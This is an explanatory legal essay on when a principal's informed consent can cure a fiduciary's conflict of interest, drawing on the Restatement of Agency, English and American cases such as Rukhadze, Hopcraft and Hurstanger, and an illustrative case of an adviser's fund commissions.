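# Informed consent to fiduciary conflicts of interest when the principal cannot understand the disclosure

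## What is a fiduciary conflict, and why can the principal's consent cure it?

A fiduciary is a person or firm that has undertaken to act for someone else, the principal, and must put the principal's interests ahead of its own. Lawyers usually call the principal a client, and trust lawyers say beneficiary. Trustees, solicitors, company directors and many kinds of agent are fiduciaries, and so in many cases are the advisers who manage people's savings. Their duty of loyalty requires them to act for the principal's benefit and forbids them to use their position to benefit themselves or a third party. A conflict of interest exists when the fiduciary's own interest, or a duty it owes to someone else, could conflict with its duty to the principal. The law forbids fiduciaries to act under such a conflict unless the principal, properly informed, agrees to it.

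The best-known early case on trustees is *Keech v Sandford*, which the English Court of Chancery decided in 1726. A trustee held a lease of a market's profits on behalf of a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took a new lease for himself. The judge did not accuse him of fraud, and the child could not have had the lease anyway. The trustee still had to account to the child for it, because if trustees could profit from a landlord's refusal, few would try hard to secure a renewal for anyone else. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), Lord Briggs traces the modern rules to this case and attributes their strictness to human frailty. The rules exist to keep people who have promised loyalty away from temptation, so they apply to honest fiduciaries too.

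Lawyers can get into trouble by serving two clients at once. DeMott (2007), in *Disloyal Agents*, describes an English case in which a firm of solicitors acted for both the buyer and the seller of land. The firm did not tell the seller that it had lent the buyer the deposit, or that the buyer had recently come out of prison after a fraud conviction. The firm betrayed the seller by keeping this quiet, but it could not have disclosed it without betraying the buyer.

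A fiduciary can also have a conflict when their interests seem to match the principal's. In one of DeMott's examples, a racehorse's owner pays a jockey $500 to ride. A gambler privately promises the jockey $5,000 if the horse wins, and it does. The owner wanted to win too, but the jockey was disloyal because the side payment gave him a reason to push the horse harder than an owner planning other races might have liked.

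Many people we rely on are not fiduciaries. In the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), car buyers complained that the dealers who arranged their loans had taken commissions from the lenders and disclosed them only partly or not at all. The court held that the dealers owed the buyers no duty of loyalty. A dealer who offers to find a finance package is still visibly trying to sell a car, so no reasonable onlooker would suppose that it had set aside its own interests.

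### Agency and its duties of loyalty

The law that applies to advisers is usually agency law. Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard American definition of agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when a principal shows that she agrees to have an agent act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent agrees to do so. The Institute is a private body, and its Restatements summarise judge-made law. They are not statutes, but courts rely on them heavily.

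Acting on someone's behalf here means having the power to change her legal position, for instance by making a contract that binds her. A stockbroker has this power, but a garage mechanic, who provides a service, does not. Control means that the principal can give new instructions at any time, even if she promised not to. The parties' own label for their relationship does not determine whether it is an agency. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that if a contract creates an agency in substance, the fiduciary duties remain even if the contract disclaims all of them.

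Section 8.01 sets out an agent's general duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship, and sections 8.02 to 8.05 apply that duty to recurring situations. An agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with its work for the principal (8.02). It may not be the other party to a transaction with the principal, or act for that party (8.03). It may not compete with the principal, or help her competitors, while the relationship lasts (8.04). It may not use her property or confidential information for its own purposes or anyone else's (8.05). Under section 8.06, conduct that would otherwise breach any of these five duties is not a breach if the principal consents, on conditions that include disclosure of the material facts, meaning those that would reasonably affect her judgment.

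### Ana's savings

An invented case shows what is at stake. Ana has $100,000 of savings and has given a financial adviser authority to invest the money for her, which makes the adviser her agent. The adviser can place it in fund A, which charges 0.10% a year, or in fund B, which is similar, charges 0.60% a year and pays the adviser for the business. Suppose that both funds grow by 5% a year before fees, and simply subtract the fee from the growth. After 20 years Ana has:

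Fund A (4.9% a year): $100,000 × 1.049²⁰ ≈ $260,300

Fund B (4.4% a year): $100,000 × 1.044²⁰ ≈ $236,600

Fund B leaves her about $23,700 poorer. The figures are illustrative, not a forecast, but as with real fees, the first-year difference understates the total loss. That difference is only about $500, and multiplying it by 20 gives $10,000, less than half the true amount. The actual loss is larger because the fee is charged on a growing balance and the money paid in fees would itself have grown.

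The payment from fund B is a benefit from a third party, so section 8.02 forbids the adviser to take it without Ana's consent. Sitkoff (2013), in *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors Under the Law of Agency*, describes a similar 1999 Delaware case, O'Malley v. Boris. A client complained that his broker had moved customers' cash to a new fund in return for a stake in a joint venture with that fund. The court let the claim go forward and held that the broker should have told its clients it was using the transfer of their money to buy its stake.

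### Why the principal may waive the rule

Courts are strict with a fiduciary who profits without asking for the principal's consent. The defendants in the Rukhadze case had worked for two linked firms and took for themselves a contract that one of the firms had been pursuing, to recover the scattered assets of a rich Georgian businessman after his death. The trial judge put their net profit at $179 million, let them keep a quarter for their work and skill, and ordered them to hand over the rest. They asked the UK Supreme Court to change the law so that a fiduciary could keep whatever it would have earned anyway without a breach. The court affirmed the existing rule, which does not allow that defence, or the defence that the principal would have agreed if asked. Nor is it enough that the principal knew about the profit, because she must have given fully informed consent to the fiduciary's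 keeping it. In its Hopcraft judgment a few months later, the court called such consent the fiduciary's only defence.

The principal's consent can lift such a strict rule partly because the rule exists to protect her. English law treats an unauthorised profit as the principal's property from the moment the fiduciary receives it, so she can let him keep it, just as she could give away anything else she owns. Sitkoff argues that the ban on self-dealing protects the principal from an agent who might be tempted to favour himself quietly, and that the reason for the ban no longer applies once she knows what he proposes and agrees to it.

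The principal may also do better with the conflict than without it. In Sitkoff's example, an adviser's firm is underwriting a share issue and so holds shares that would suit the client. A flat prohibition would keep her from buying them through her chosen adviser. *How Contractual Terms Shape Fiduciary Duties* likewise treats a fully informed principal's freedom to relax the rule as a purpose that competes with deterrence, because she may gain commercially by relaxing it. The D.C. Bar, the lawyers' association of Washington, D.C., dates the legal profession's acceptance of client waivers to the American Bar Association's 1908 ethical canons at the latest.

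Perhaps Ana's adviser charges her nothing and lives on what fund B pays, while every adviser without such a tie charges an upfront fee. If that fee were more than about $9,100, paying it out of her savings and putting the rest in fund A would leave her worse off than using the conflicted adviser, assuming the advice is otherwise equally good. She might reasonably prefer a conflicted adviser to an expensive one, or to having no adviser at all.

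The Restatement's commentary, which Sitkoff quotes, gives another reason for leaving the choice with the principal. An agent who stands to gain cannot judge impartially whether the gain will do harm, and the principal alone can assess what it means for her interests. DeMott makes the same argument about the jockey. If he had told the owner about the gambler's promise, the owner could have considered whether the money would make him ride better or worse, and responded accordingly.

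Scholars have criticized this arrangement from opposite directions. Tamar Frankel, whom the legal scholar Laby quotes, argued in 1995 that courts should refuse to enforce sweeping waivers that could undermine a relationship built on trust. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, argues that the underlying rule is too strict and that it is unsound to require a trustee to act solely in the beneficiary's interest. Sitkoff takes a middle position. He regards most fiduciary duties as defaults that the parties can change, but he accepts a core that they cannot, including the duty of good faith, because principals in trust and agency relationships are commonly neither sophisticated nor fully informed. Federated Investors, a fund manager with an interest in the rules on payments to advisers, sponsored his paper, but on these points he follows the Restatement closely, and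 his concession about unsophisticated clients hardly helps the industry.

The arguments for waiver from advantage and from the principal's own judgment work only if she can tell a good bargain from a bad one. The argument from ownership requires less understanding, since people may give their property away foolishly, but even a giver must have some idea of what she is giving.

### Permission before, permission after, and release

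People use "waiver" for several different acts, and Ana could perform any of four. If the adviser tells her about the two funds and the payment, and she then approves the move to fund B, she has given informed consent in the ordinary sense and the adviser commits no breach.

She might instead sign a form when she opens the account, agreeing that the adviser may put her money in funds that pay the adviser for the business. This is advance consent, because no particular fund has been chosen yet. Under the Restatement, such consent is valid for acts of a specified type that the parties could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. DeMott notes that open-ended advance consent to disloyal conduct has no effect.

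Suppose the adviser never asked for Ana's consent, and she discovers the payment a year later and decides to let it stand. This is ratification, and where it is valid, the law treats the act as if she had permitted it. With a release, by contrast, Ana might accept $5,000 from the adviser in exchange for giving up her right to sue. The switch to fund B would still be a breach, but she could no longer claim for it. Principals sometimes sign releases when the relationship ends, and *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) discusses them alongside consent.

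Ana can know much more at some of these moments than at others. She knows least when she opens the account, because she is agreeing to future events whose details are not yet settled. Before a particular switch, she can compare the two funds if the adviser shows her both. After the switch, she may learn exactly what the adviser received, but by then she can only decide how to respond.

None of the four is the same as agreeing to have an agent. DeMott compares consent to disloyalty with consent to what would otherwise be an intentional wrong such as a battery, which requires actual willingness that this conduct occur. Hiring an adviser shows no such willingness. The parties can avoid the requirement, however, by defining the agent's task so narrowly that the troublesome conduct falls outside it, and an agreement about scope can bind even though one side withheld material information. Auction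 houses do something similar when they reserve the right to cancel a sale over the objections of the owner they are selling for. If Ana's adviser could define its job as choosing only among funds that pay it, she would lose much of the protection that consent is meant to give her before anyone asked for her consent.

### What the cure takes for granted

If the adviser gives Ana a page accurately stating that fund B charges 0.60% a year and pays the adviser a commission, she still has to decide whether to consent. To do so, she has to find out that a similar fund charges 0.10%, calculate what the extra half a percentage point a year would cost her over two decades, and compare that with the price of unconflicted advice. She also has to judge how far the commission influenced the recommendation, which she cannot determine from the page. She may not know enough about finance to do any of this,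 which may be why she hired an adviser.

The law's cure for a conflict therefore assumes that Ana can judge what she is told, though legal usage is inconsistent on whether she must. JD Supra's *When a written informed consent to a lawyer’s or trustee’s self-dealing* distinguishes "objective" from "subjective" informed consent. A competent person gives objective consent by formally agreeing after hearing the facts and the law, even if she did not understand them.

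## What must be disclosed, and must the principal understand it?

Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, Ana's consent protects her adviser only if he acts in good faith, discloses the material facts and otherwise deals fairly with her when obtaining it. Her consent must also cover either a particular act or, if she gives it in advance, a specified and foreseeable type of act.

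Most of this concerns the adviser's conduct, and none of it refers to what Ana understands. Other branches of fiduciary law do refer to the principal's understanding, and judges in commission cases have had to consider what a client could understand from a disclosure as well as what it contained.

### What the agent has to do

DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter, points out that an agent is still a fiduciary while asking for consent. Unlike a car dealer, who can keep quiet about his profit margin when haggling with a customer, an adviser who wants his client to relax the duty of loyalty is bound by that duty while he negotiates.

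The adviser must disclose to Ana every material fact that he knows, has reason to know or should know would reasonably affect her judgment. If he should have realised that half a percentage point a year would matter to her, he must tell her that fund A charges less, even if he sincerely believes that she would not care. He must also act in good faith and deal fairly with her, which takes more than accurate disclosure. If he produces an accurate notice at the end of a long meeting and calls it a formality, he has disclosed the conflict but has hardly dealt fairly.

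A fiduciary can act honestly and still disclose too little. In Boardman v Phipps (1966), a solicitor advised a family trust that held a minority stake in a poorly performing textile company. He and one of the beneficiaries bought most of the other shares with their own money, reorganised the company, and made large profits for themselves and the trust. The courts accepted that both men had acted honestly, and the solicitor had written to the beneficiaries about the plan. But the trial judge found that he had not told one of them, John Phipps, enough about it. The House of Lords held by three to two that the two men must account for their profit, less a generous allowance for their work.

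Consent can also fail because it is too broad. DeMott describes company directors who awarded themselves shares under a plan that the shareholders had approved but that put no meaningful limit on the awards. A Delaware court held in 2012 that approval of the plan did not amount to approval of the awards, so the directors had to prove that the amounts were fair. Consent to one kind of disloyalty also does not cover another. DeMott borrows an example from the law of assault, in which a man who agrees to a fist fight has not agreed to have his finger bitten off. Similarly, if Ana approves a commission from fund B, she has not agreed to let her adviser sell her his own shares.

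Courts sometimes find consent without express disclosure when the principal already knows how the trade works. In one of DeMott's cases, a photographer who specialised in babies complained that her picture agency was accepting baby pictures from her competitors. The court held that she had impliedly consented by choosing an agency whose business, as she knew, was to offer buyers a range of similar images. In New York's Rivkin case (2008), an estate agency could let different members of staff bid for the same house on behalf of different buyers, since everyone expects that. But a single agent acting for two of the bidders had to tell both and get their consent, because he could not negotiate the lowest price for each.

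If Ana later disputes her consent, her adviser will have to prove that he made full disclosure. In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the car-finance case, the UK Supreme Court placed this burden on whoever paid or received the commission. The court also confirmed that it is not enough to put the principal on inquiry, which means giving her a hint that a more suspicious person would have followed up. The leading authority is *Dunne v English* (1874), which held that an agent negotiating a sale could not simply tell his principal that he would have an interest in the purchase, but had to tell him everything material that he knew about it.

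As Rukhadze showed, the agent cannot escape the burden by proving that the principal would have agreed. American law has the same rule because, DeMott explains, an agent who could rely on consent the principal never gave might act first and hope that a good result would suggest the principal would have agreed. A test based on what a reasonable principal would have accepted is no better, because it takes the decision away from the actual principal.

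### The principal who does not wish to know

Section 8.06 contains two exceptions to the duty of disclosure. The agent need not disclose facts that the principal has shown she already knows or "does not wish to know".

The second exception has sensible uses, though it looks odd in a rule about informed consent. Ana might say, "I realise the funds pay you, and I assume it's the usual amount. Please don't send me the details." She has decided that the details are not worth her time, and forcing them on her by law would show less respect for her judgment.

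The exception applies only if Ana has shown by her words or conduct that she does not want the facts, and she can hardly do this without some idea of what she is turning down. The adviser must still act in good faith and deal fairly, so he cannot talk her into declining information that he knows would change her mind.

Leaving a document unread is probably not enough to show that a principal does not wish to know what it says. Mr Johnson, one of the car buyers in the Hopcraft case, signed his finance papers without reading them. The trial judge found that he had deliberately chosen not to read them and had shown an "almost wilful disregard" of the information. Mr Johnson said that the dealer handed him an enormous amount of paperwork and that the process felt rushed. English law governed his case, so section 8.06 did not apply, but the facts are a good test of it. He did not know that lenders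 commonly paid dealers commission, so it would be a stretch to conclude that he had told anyone he did not wish to know about it.

The exception is also evidence that section 8.06 does not require full comprehension, because when a principal declines to hear the facts, her consent is valid even though she does not understand them. One could reply that she understands the decision she is making, which is to trust her agent about those facts.

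### When the amount matters

Fiduciaries do not have to disclose every fact about a commission, and the courts have not always insisted on the amount. In Imperial Mercantile Credit Association v Coleman (1873), a company director who was also a stockbroker told his fellow directors that he was receiving a commission on a transaction with the company. He did not say how much, and it was far more than a stockbroker's usual commission. The House of Lords held the disclosure inadequate. The UK Supreme Court later reasoned that the same words might have been enough for an ordinary commission, because the other directors could then have formed an accurate idea of his interest.

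The other case, Anangel, concerned shipowners who hired a naval architect to negotiate the purchase of ships he had designed. The owners knew the shipbuilders were paying him for his designs and for promoting sales, but not how much. The payments were ordinary and did not affect the price, so the claim failed.

The directors and the shipowners were business people who knew roughly how large such payments were. The borrowers in Hurstanger v Wilson, a 2007 Court of Appeal case, did not. They had borrowed £8,000 through a broker. Tettenborn (2007), in *Not-so-secret commissions*, a message to an academic mailing list written on the day of the judgment, reports that the broker received a £1,000 fee from the borrowers and £240 from the lender. The borrowers had signed a document containing the sentence "In certain circumstances this company does pay commission to brokers." When they fell into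 arrears and the lender sued for possession of their home, they argued that the undisclosed £240 entitled them to undo the loan.

The payment created a conflict because it gave the broker a reason to look for the lender that paid the best commission instead of the one that offered the best loan (Pinsent Masons, *Wilson & Another v Hurstanger Ltd*). The court held that the broker was a fiduciary and that the borrowers had not given informed consent. New Law Journal's *Equity—Fiduciary duty—Duty not to profit from position of trust* (2007) explains that borrowers in this part of the market were likely to be vulnerable and unsophisticated, so the broker had to tell them the amount of the commission. Lord Justice Tuckey thought that only a figure would make them appreciate the conflict. The court considered it disproportionate to undo the whole loan and instead ordered the lender to pay the borrowers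 the equivalent of the commission.

The court nevertheless held that the £240 was not a secret commission, so the lender had not committed the civil wrong of bribery. The borrowers had signed the document and "must be taken to have understood what it said". On the question of consent, however, they were too unsophisticated to see the importance of the disclosure without a figure. People often understand a sentence but miss its consequences, so the two findings don't quite contradict each other. But together they allowed a lender to avoid liability for bribery with a disclosure that nobody thought good enough for consent.

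In Hopcraft, the UK Supreme Court rejected the half-way position that partial disclosure can defeat a claim for bribery but not one for breach of fiduciary duty. The legal objection to a bribe is to the fiduciary's conflict of interest, not to the secrecy that may hide it. Only full disclosure of the material facts, followed by consent, removes that objection. The same standard therefore applies to both claims, although what counts as material depends on the circumstances.

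### The car-finance cases

Hopcraft combined the claims of three customers who had bought four second-hand cars on hire purchase. The sums in the judgment, rounded to the nearest pound, were:

| Purchase | Credit | Interest | Commission | Commission as share of interest | What the papers disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Hopcraft's Fiat, 2014 | £8,280 | £2,452 | £183 | 7% | Nothing |
| Mr Wrench's Audi, 2015 | £5,995 | £2,213 | £180 | 8% | That commission might be payable |
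| Mr Wrench's BMW, 2017 | £8,750 | £1,579 | £409 | 26% | That commission might be payable |
| Mr Johnson's Suzuki, 2017 | £6,399 | £2,635 | £1,651 | 63% | That commission might be payable |

The dealer who sold Mr Wrench the BMW could set the interest rate between 3.25% and 8.25%, and earned more commission the higher the rate. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British consumer lending, banned such arrangements in motor finance from 2021.

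In October 2024 the Court of Appeal found for all three customers and held that the dealers were fiduciaries. The UK Supreme Court reversed the fiduciary finding in August 2025. Under the test in its *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), a person becomes a fiduciary by taking responsibility for someone else's property or affairs when he knows, or ought to appreciate, that the other person will expect loyalty.

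The customers' barrister argued that the dealer and the customer are opponents while they settle the price of the car, but that once they turn to finance, they are on the same side, negotiating with the lender. The court thought this unrealistic because the dealer has its own interest to protect until the end of the sale. A customer who cannot get acceptable finance will not buy the car, and the dealer may have to cut the price to save the sale. Three of the four dealers had told the customer that they would find the best or most suitable finance, but the court held that such a statement is not an offer to act unselfishly. Similarly, diners may trust a wine waiter's recommendation without supposing that he has given up the restaurant's interest in selling wine.

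In an informal message to the same mailing list, the legal scholar Peter Watts agreed that there was no fiduciary relationship in Ms Hopcraft's case, but he found Mr Wrench's case less clear and was inclined to think there was one in Mr Johnson's. The Supreme Court's approach lets people tell in advance who owes them loyalty, but it leaves out much of what makes customers need protection. The court accepted that customers typically know far less about finance than dealers do, and may depend on them and trust them. Under its approach, none of that makes a dealer a fiduciary unless the dealer has undertaken to be loyal.

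Since the dealers owed no such duty, the court did not decide whether the warning that commission might be payable would have been adequate disclosure. It seems very unlikely to have been adequate for Mr Johnson, because it gave no figure and he had no reason to expect a commission of that size.

The FCA's rules imposed a weaker duty. A dealer had to disclose that a commission existed if it could affect the dealer's impartiality or the customer's decision, but had to give the amount only if the customer asked. Under fiduciary law, the fiduciary must volunteer the material facts unless the principal has declined them. The difference is greatest for people like Mr Johnson, who do not know there is anything to ask about.

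Mr Johnson still won, under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets courts reopen a credit agreement if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. The commission was 55% of everything he paid for credit, including fees, and the Supreme Court regarded its size as a powerful sign of unfairness. The dealer's contract also obliged it to offer every customer to one lender, FirstRand, before any other, but the dealer had given him a document presenting its recommendation as a choice from a panel of 22 lenders. The court ordered FirstRand to pay him the whole £1,650.95 commission with interest.

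The borrower's failure to read the papers counted only slightly against him. The court doubted that a lender could reasonably expect someone so commercially unsophisticated to have read and understood such documents in detail. The clause about commission was among many other terms, and nobody had drawn his attention to it. He had also signed a standard declaration that he had read the pre-contract information, which suggests that such declarations prove little.

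Even the amount of the commission might have confused Mr Johnson. He said that he would have gone to another dealer if he had known it, but the trial judge found that he wrongly believed the commission had affected the price of the car. Customers did pay for the commission, but through the interest the lender charged its borrowers. The Supreme Court still thought that the amount would have been a major consideration for him or any similar customer, and did not require him to prove that he would have turned down the deal.

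The FCA has since based a compensation scheme on these findings, for agreements made between April 2007 and November 2024. According to Mondaq's *Motor Finance Redress*, the scheme presumes a relationship unfair if the lender or dealer did not adequately disclose a commission linked to an interest rate the dealer could adjust, a tie between dealer and lender, or a high commission. A commission is high if it is at least 39% of the cost of credit and at least 10% of the loan. Mr Johnson's commission was well above both thresholds, while Ms Hopcraft's was about 2% of her loan. Because the presumption depends on what the firms disclosed, it can be applied without finding out what millions of customers read or understood.

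LBC's *Motor finance compensation scheme set for legal challenge next February* (2026) puts the scheme at £9.1 billion, with 12.1 million eligible agreements and an average payment of £829. ABC Money's *FCA sets rules for car finance settlement offers* (2026) reports that the FCA expects £7.5 billion to reach customers. At £829 each, that would cover about nine million agreements, or three-quarters of those eligible.

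Most payments are on hold while the courts consider challenges to the scheme from three lenders and a consumer group. Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026) reports that the Upper Tribunal suspended parts of the scheme in July 2026 and will hear the case between 16 February and 3 March 2027. The FCA expects payments in 2027 if the scheme is upheld and nobody appeals, but an appeal or a defeat could delay them until 2028 or later. In November it agreed that lenders could offer settlements in the meantime, provided they pay at least as much as the scheme would. ABC Money notes that customers who accept cannot claim more later, even if the legal outcome would have entitled them to it.

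### Disclosure or comprehension?

Trust law comes closest to requiring comprehension. Under section 97 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a beneficiary's consent protects a trustee from liability for a breach only if, among other conditions, she was aware of her rights and of all the material facts and implications that the trustee knew or should have known. A trustee cannot meet this condition simply by handing over a document, because it depends on what the beneficiary actually knows. The word "implications" extends the requirement to the consequences of the facts. For example, a beneficiary may know that a fund charges 0.60% but be unaware of the implication, which is how the fee will affect her savings.

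The English authority is Re Pauling's Settlement Trusts, from the early 1960s. A bank acting as trustee advanced money to a family's young adult children, and much of it went to benefit their parents. The children later sued the bank, which argued that they had agreed. Mr Justice Wilberforce held that a court must look at all the circumstances and consider whether it would be fair to let a beneficiary who had concurred in a breach of trust then sue the trustee. The beneficiary need not know that the act is a breach, but he must fully understand what he is concurring in. This test requires less knowledge of the law than the American rule in section 97, under which the beneficiary must know her rights, but it requires at least as much understanding of the transaction.

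American securities regulation takes a different approach. Under a 2019 interpretation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an investment adviser must disclose a conflict specifically enough for the client to be able to understand it and decide whether to consent, but need not establish that each client did understand. However, the adviser may not infer or accept consent when he knows, or reasonably should know, that the client has not understood the nature and importance of the conflict. The SEC also considers some conflicts too complex for disclosure to address.

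Judges usually take a position between these two, adjusting what must be disclosed to the kind of person receiving it. In Farah Constructions v Say-Dee (2007), a dispute between partners in a property development, the High Court of Australia held that no formula determines when consent is fully informed, and that whether a disclosure is sufficient can depend on the sophistication and intelligence of the people who receive it. The court in Hurstanger applied the same idea when it required a figure, because the borrowers would not have grasped the conflict without one. In Anangel, the clients were well informed, so they needed less disclosure.

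On this approach, how much the agent must disclose depends on what the principal is likely to understand, but the agent does not have to prove that the principal actually understood. The latest English authority fits this approach. In it, the UK Supreme Court describes disclosure as putting the principal in a position to make an informed decision, which is close to the SEC's wording. The court did not have to decide what happens when a fiduciary gives a clear and complete explanation that the principal still does not understand.

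There are practical reasons not to require proof that the client understood. A fiduciary has much more control over what he discloses than over what the client understands. He also bears the burden of proof, and years later he may have a signed notice but no record of what the client was thinking. If he had to prove comprehension, a client whose investment had gone badly could undo a fair arrangement by claiming she had been confused.

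But Sitkoff's argument for allowing consent suggests that the principal must understand the disclosure. The argument is that a principal who knows about the self-dealing no longer needs the ban, but if she has received the facts and cannot use them, she is no better protected than before. The adviser who wrote the explanation also profits from her consent. DeMott's own formula, that the principal must be "in possession of material facts", does not settle the question, because someone can possess a document without understanding much of it.

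The difference in strictness may also reflect the cases that reached the courts. The beneficiaries in trust cases often did not choose their trustee and may be young or dependent on their families, while investment clients hire an adviser and can leave. This explanation does not help a client like Ana, who chose her adviser freely but understands very little of what he does.

### Three notices to Ana

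Suppose fund B pays Ana's adviser 0.40% of her balance each year, about $400 in the first year. He might send her any of three notices before he invests her money.

A notice reading "We may receive commission from the funds we recommend" would almost certainly fail. It does not give the amount or mention the cheaper fund. At most it puts Ana on inquiry, which has not been enough since Dunne v English. The word "may" is misleading, because fund B will certainly pay her adviser. In its interpretation, the SEC rejects telling clients that an adviser "may" have a conflict when he already has one. The notice could be enough only if Ana already knew the rest, as the shipowners did, or had told her adviser that she did not want to hear it.

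He might instead write, "Fund B charges you 0.60% a year and pays us 0.40% of your balance each year." Ana would then know the exact rate of the commission, which is close to what the Hurstanger borrowers lacked. But they needed to be told the amount, and a percentage of a changing balance is harder to grasp than £240. More seriously, the notice leaves out fund A. An adviser should know that a client choosing a fund would want to hear about a similar one at a sixth of the price, so section 8.06 requires him to mention it. With that addition, the notice probably satisfies both the Restatement and the SEC if Ana is comfortable with percentages and compound growth. If she is not, Farah and Hurstanger suggest that he should do the arithmetic for her.

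The third notice does so: "If both funds grow by 5% a year before fees, fund B will leave you about $23,700 worse off after 20 years than fund A." If the adviser were Ana's trustee, section 97 would require that she be aware of this implication. But this notice alone does not disclose a conflict, because Ana would learn that fund B is expensive without learning that her adviser has a reason to recommend it. She needs to know about the commission as well as the cost.

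The cost also depends on the growth rate the adviser assumes. At 3% annual growth before fees, the difference after 20 years is about $16,400, and at 7% it is about $34,000. He could halve the apparent cost of his conflict by choosing a cautious forecast, and every number in the notice would still be correct. The duty of good faith has to cover that choice, because a rule about disclosing facts does not easily apply to it.

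Now suppose he sends Ana everything: the commission, both funds' charges, and the 20-year cost at several growth rates. She reads it twice and tells him, "I don't really follow this, but I trust you, so I'll sign." Her consent may well be valid under the wording of section 8.06, unless fair dealing requires him to keep explaining. He could not rely on it under the SEC's interpretation, because she has told him she does not understand. If he were her trustee, her consent would also fail under section 97 and Re Pauling's.

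## When does approval after the event excuse a breach?

Suppose Ana's adviser puts her savings in fund B, takes the commission and tells her nothing. A year later, she finds the payment on a statement. She can still ratify what he did, but a valid ratification would end her claim against him.

The American rules on approval after the event are in chapter 4 of the Restatement of Agency. Most of that chapter concerns agents who exceed their authority, for instance by signing a contract the principal never approved, so its rules have to be fair to the other party to the contract as well as to the principal. The chapter matters for disloyal agents too, because a principal who adopts her agent's act usually frees the agent from liability to her for it.

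### How a principal ratifies

A principal can ratify an act only if the person who did it was her agent or claimed to be (section 4.03). The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a company called AC Referral sent an unlawful text-message advertisement to phone numbers it had bought. The plaintiff argued that five other businesses had ratified the message, but the court held that a business cannot ratify the act of someone who was not its agent.

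The principal must have legal capacity when she ratifies (4.04). She must also ratify before events make it unfair to hold the other party to the deal, for example because that party has already withdrawn (4.05). And she must ratify the whole transaction, not just the attractive terms (4.07).

The principal can ratify by saying so, or by behaving in a way that justifies assuming she agrees (4.01). The usual example is keeping the benefit of the act. But DeMott points out in *Ratification* that a principal may keep a benefit without knowing what the agent did to get it, or because she was entitled to it anyway. In Siener v. Zeff, a Colorado case from 2008, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. A fund for victims of dishonest lawyers paid the client the same sum. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement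 by keeping this money. The court would not accept that without further inquiry into the facts, because nothing the client had signed to get the payment mentioned ratification.

Because ratification is retroactive (4.02), the principal loses her claims against the agent, and he regains any claim to be paid. But ratification does not protect him if he obtained it by misrepresentation, or if she ratified only to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's illustration, taken from a 1907 California case about a vinegar and pickle company, an agent lends his principal's money without permission and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy, which treats the loan as hers, but she does so only to recover some of her money, so her claim does not excuse his breach. DeMott explains that English law is more flexible still, because it allows a principal to ratify the transaction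 and still pursue the agent.

### Ratifying without all the facts

Under section 4.06, a ratification does not bind a principal who unknowingly lacked material facts about the original act. If Ana approves the commission because she thinks it was a single $50 payment, but it is really $400 a year, she can withdraw her approval when she learns the truth. She does not have to show that her adviser lied.

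The rule does not protect a principal who ratifies an act knowing that she is missing something. According to the Restatement's commentary, a court may conclude that she chose to take the risk if she knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, and she approved the act without investigating. This makes some sense. A shop owner who returns from holiday to find that her manager has bought extra stock might say, "Whatever you paid, it's fine," because she would rather close the matter than go through the invoices. She is much like the principal who "does not wish to know" under section 8.06.

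However, section 8.06 applies only if the principal has shown that she does not want the facts, while the commentary on ratification lets a court infer her choice from clues that she failed to follow up. That inference contrasts uncomfortably with Dunne v English, under which a hint given before the act is not enough for consent. Ratification is probably treated differently because the person relying on it is often an outsider who dealt honestly with the agent, and somebody has to bear the loss. That reasoning is much weaker when the agent himself relies on the ratification, because he has the missing facts and a duty to give them to the principal.

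The test also assumes that the principal can recognise a clue. An experienced investor who saw "trail commission 0.40%" on a statement would know what to ask next, but Ana might think it was a routine charge. If a court asked only what a reasonable person would have investigated, it could decide that she had accepted a risk she never noticed, even though section 4.06 protects people who do not realise they lack material facts.

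In the text-message case, the court required stronger grounds than that before expecting a business to investigate. Click Media, one of the businesses, had hired AC Referral and knew that it was sending marketing texts, but not that the texts were unlawful. The court held that knowing an agent is doing ordinary marketing would not make a reasonable person suspicious.

Other statements of the rule give less effect, or none, to approval by a principal who knows she lacks some of the facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with complete knowledge of all relevant events. The California Civil Code's *Section 2314 Ratification Rescinded* lets a principal undo a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts, with no exception for a principal who knew her knowledge was imperfect.

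### Beneficiaries who release or acquiesce

Trust law again requires more. Under section 1009 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted, a beneficiary can excuse a breach by consenting to it, ratifying it or releasing the trustee from liability. Each of these is invalid if the trustee obtained it by improper conduct, or if the beneficiary was unaware of either her rights or the material facts. Section 4.06 mentions only facts. If Ana's adviser were her trustee, she would need to know that he had received the commission and that she could demand it from him. The code's official comment adds that she must take some positive step, and that failing to object is not enough.

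English courts are more willing to treat a beneficiary's conduct as acquiescence, meaning that he went along with a breach and cannot complain of it later. In Holder v Holder, a Court of Appeal case reported in 1968, a farmer had named his son Victor as an executor of his will. Victor was the tenant of two of his father's farms and wanted to buy them, so he tried to resign as executor after doing a few minor tasks. He bought the farms at a public auction for a good price. One of his brothers later asked the court to set the sale aside under the rule that executors and trustees may not buy the property they are responsible for selling.

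The court refused, mainly because Victor had played almost no part in managing the estate and the family had never relied on him to protect their interests. Lord Justice Harman also held that the brother had affirmed the sale. The brother had known all the facts and accepted £2,000 of the proceeds, while Victor had taken on liabilities he could not recover to pay for the farms. The brother had not known that the law gave him a right to object, but the judge did not think this was decisive. The judge followed Re Pauling's and asked whether it would be fair to let the claim succeed. Under section 1009, the brother's ignorance of his rights would have mattered much more.

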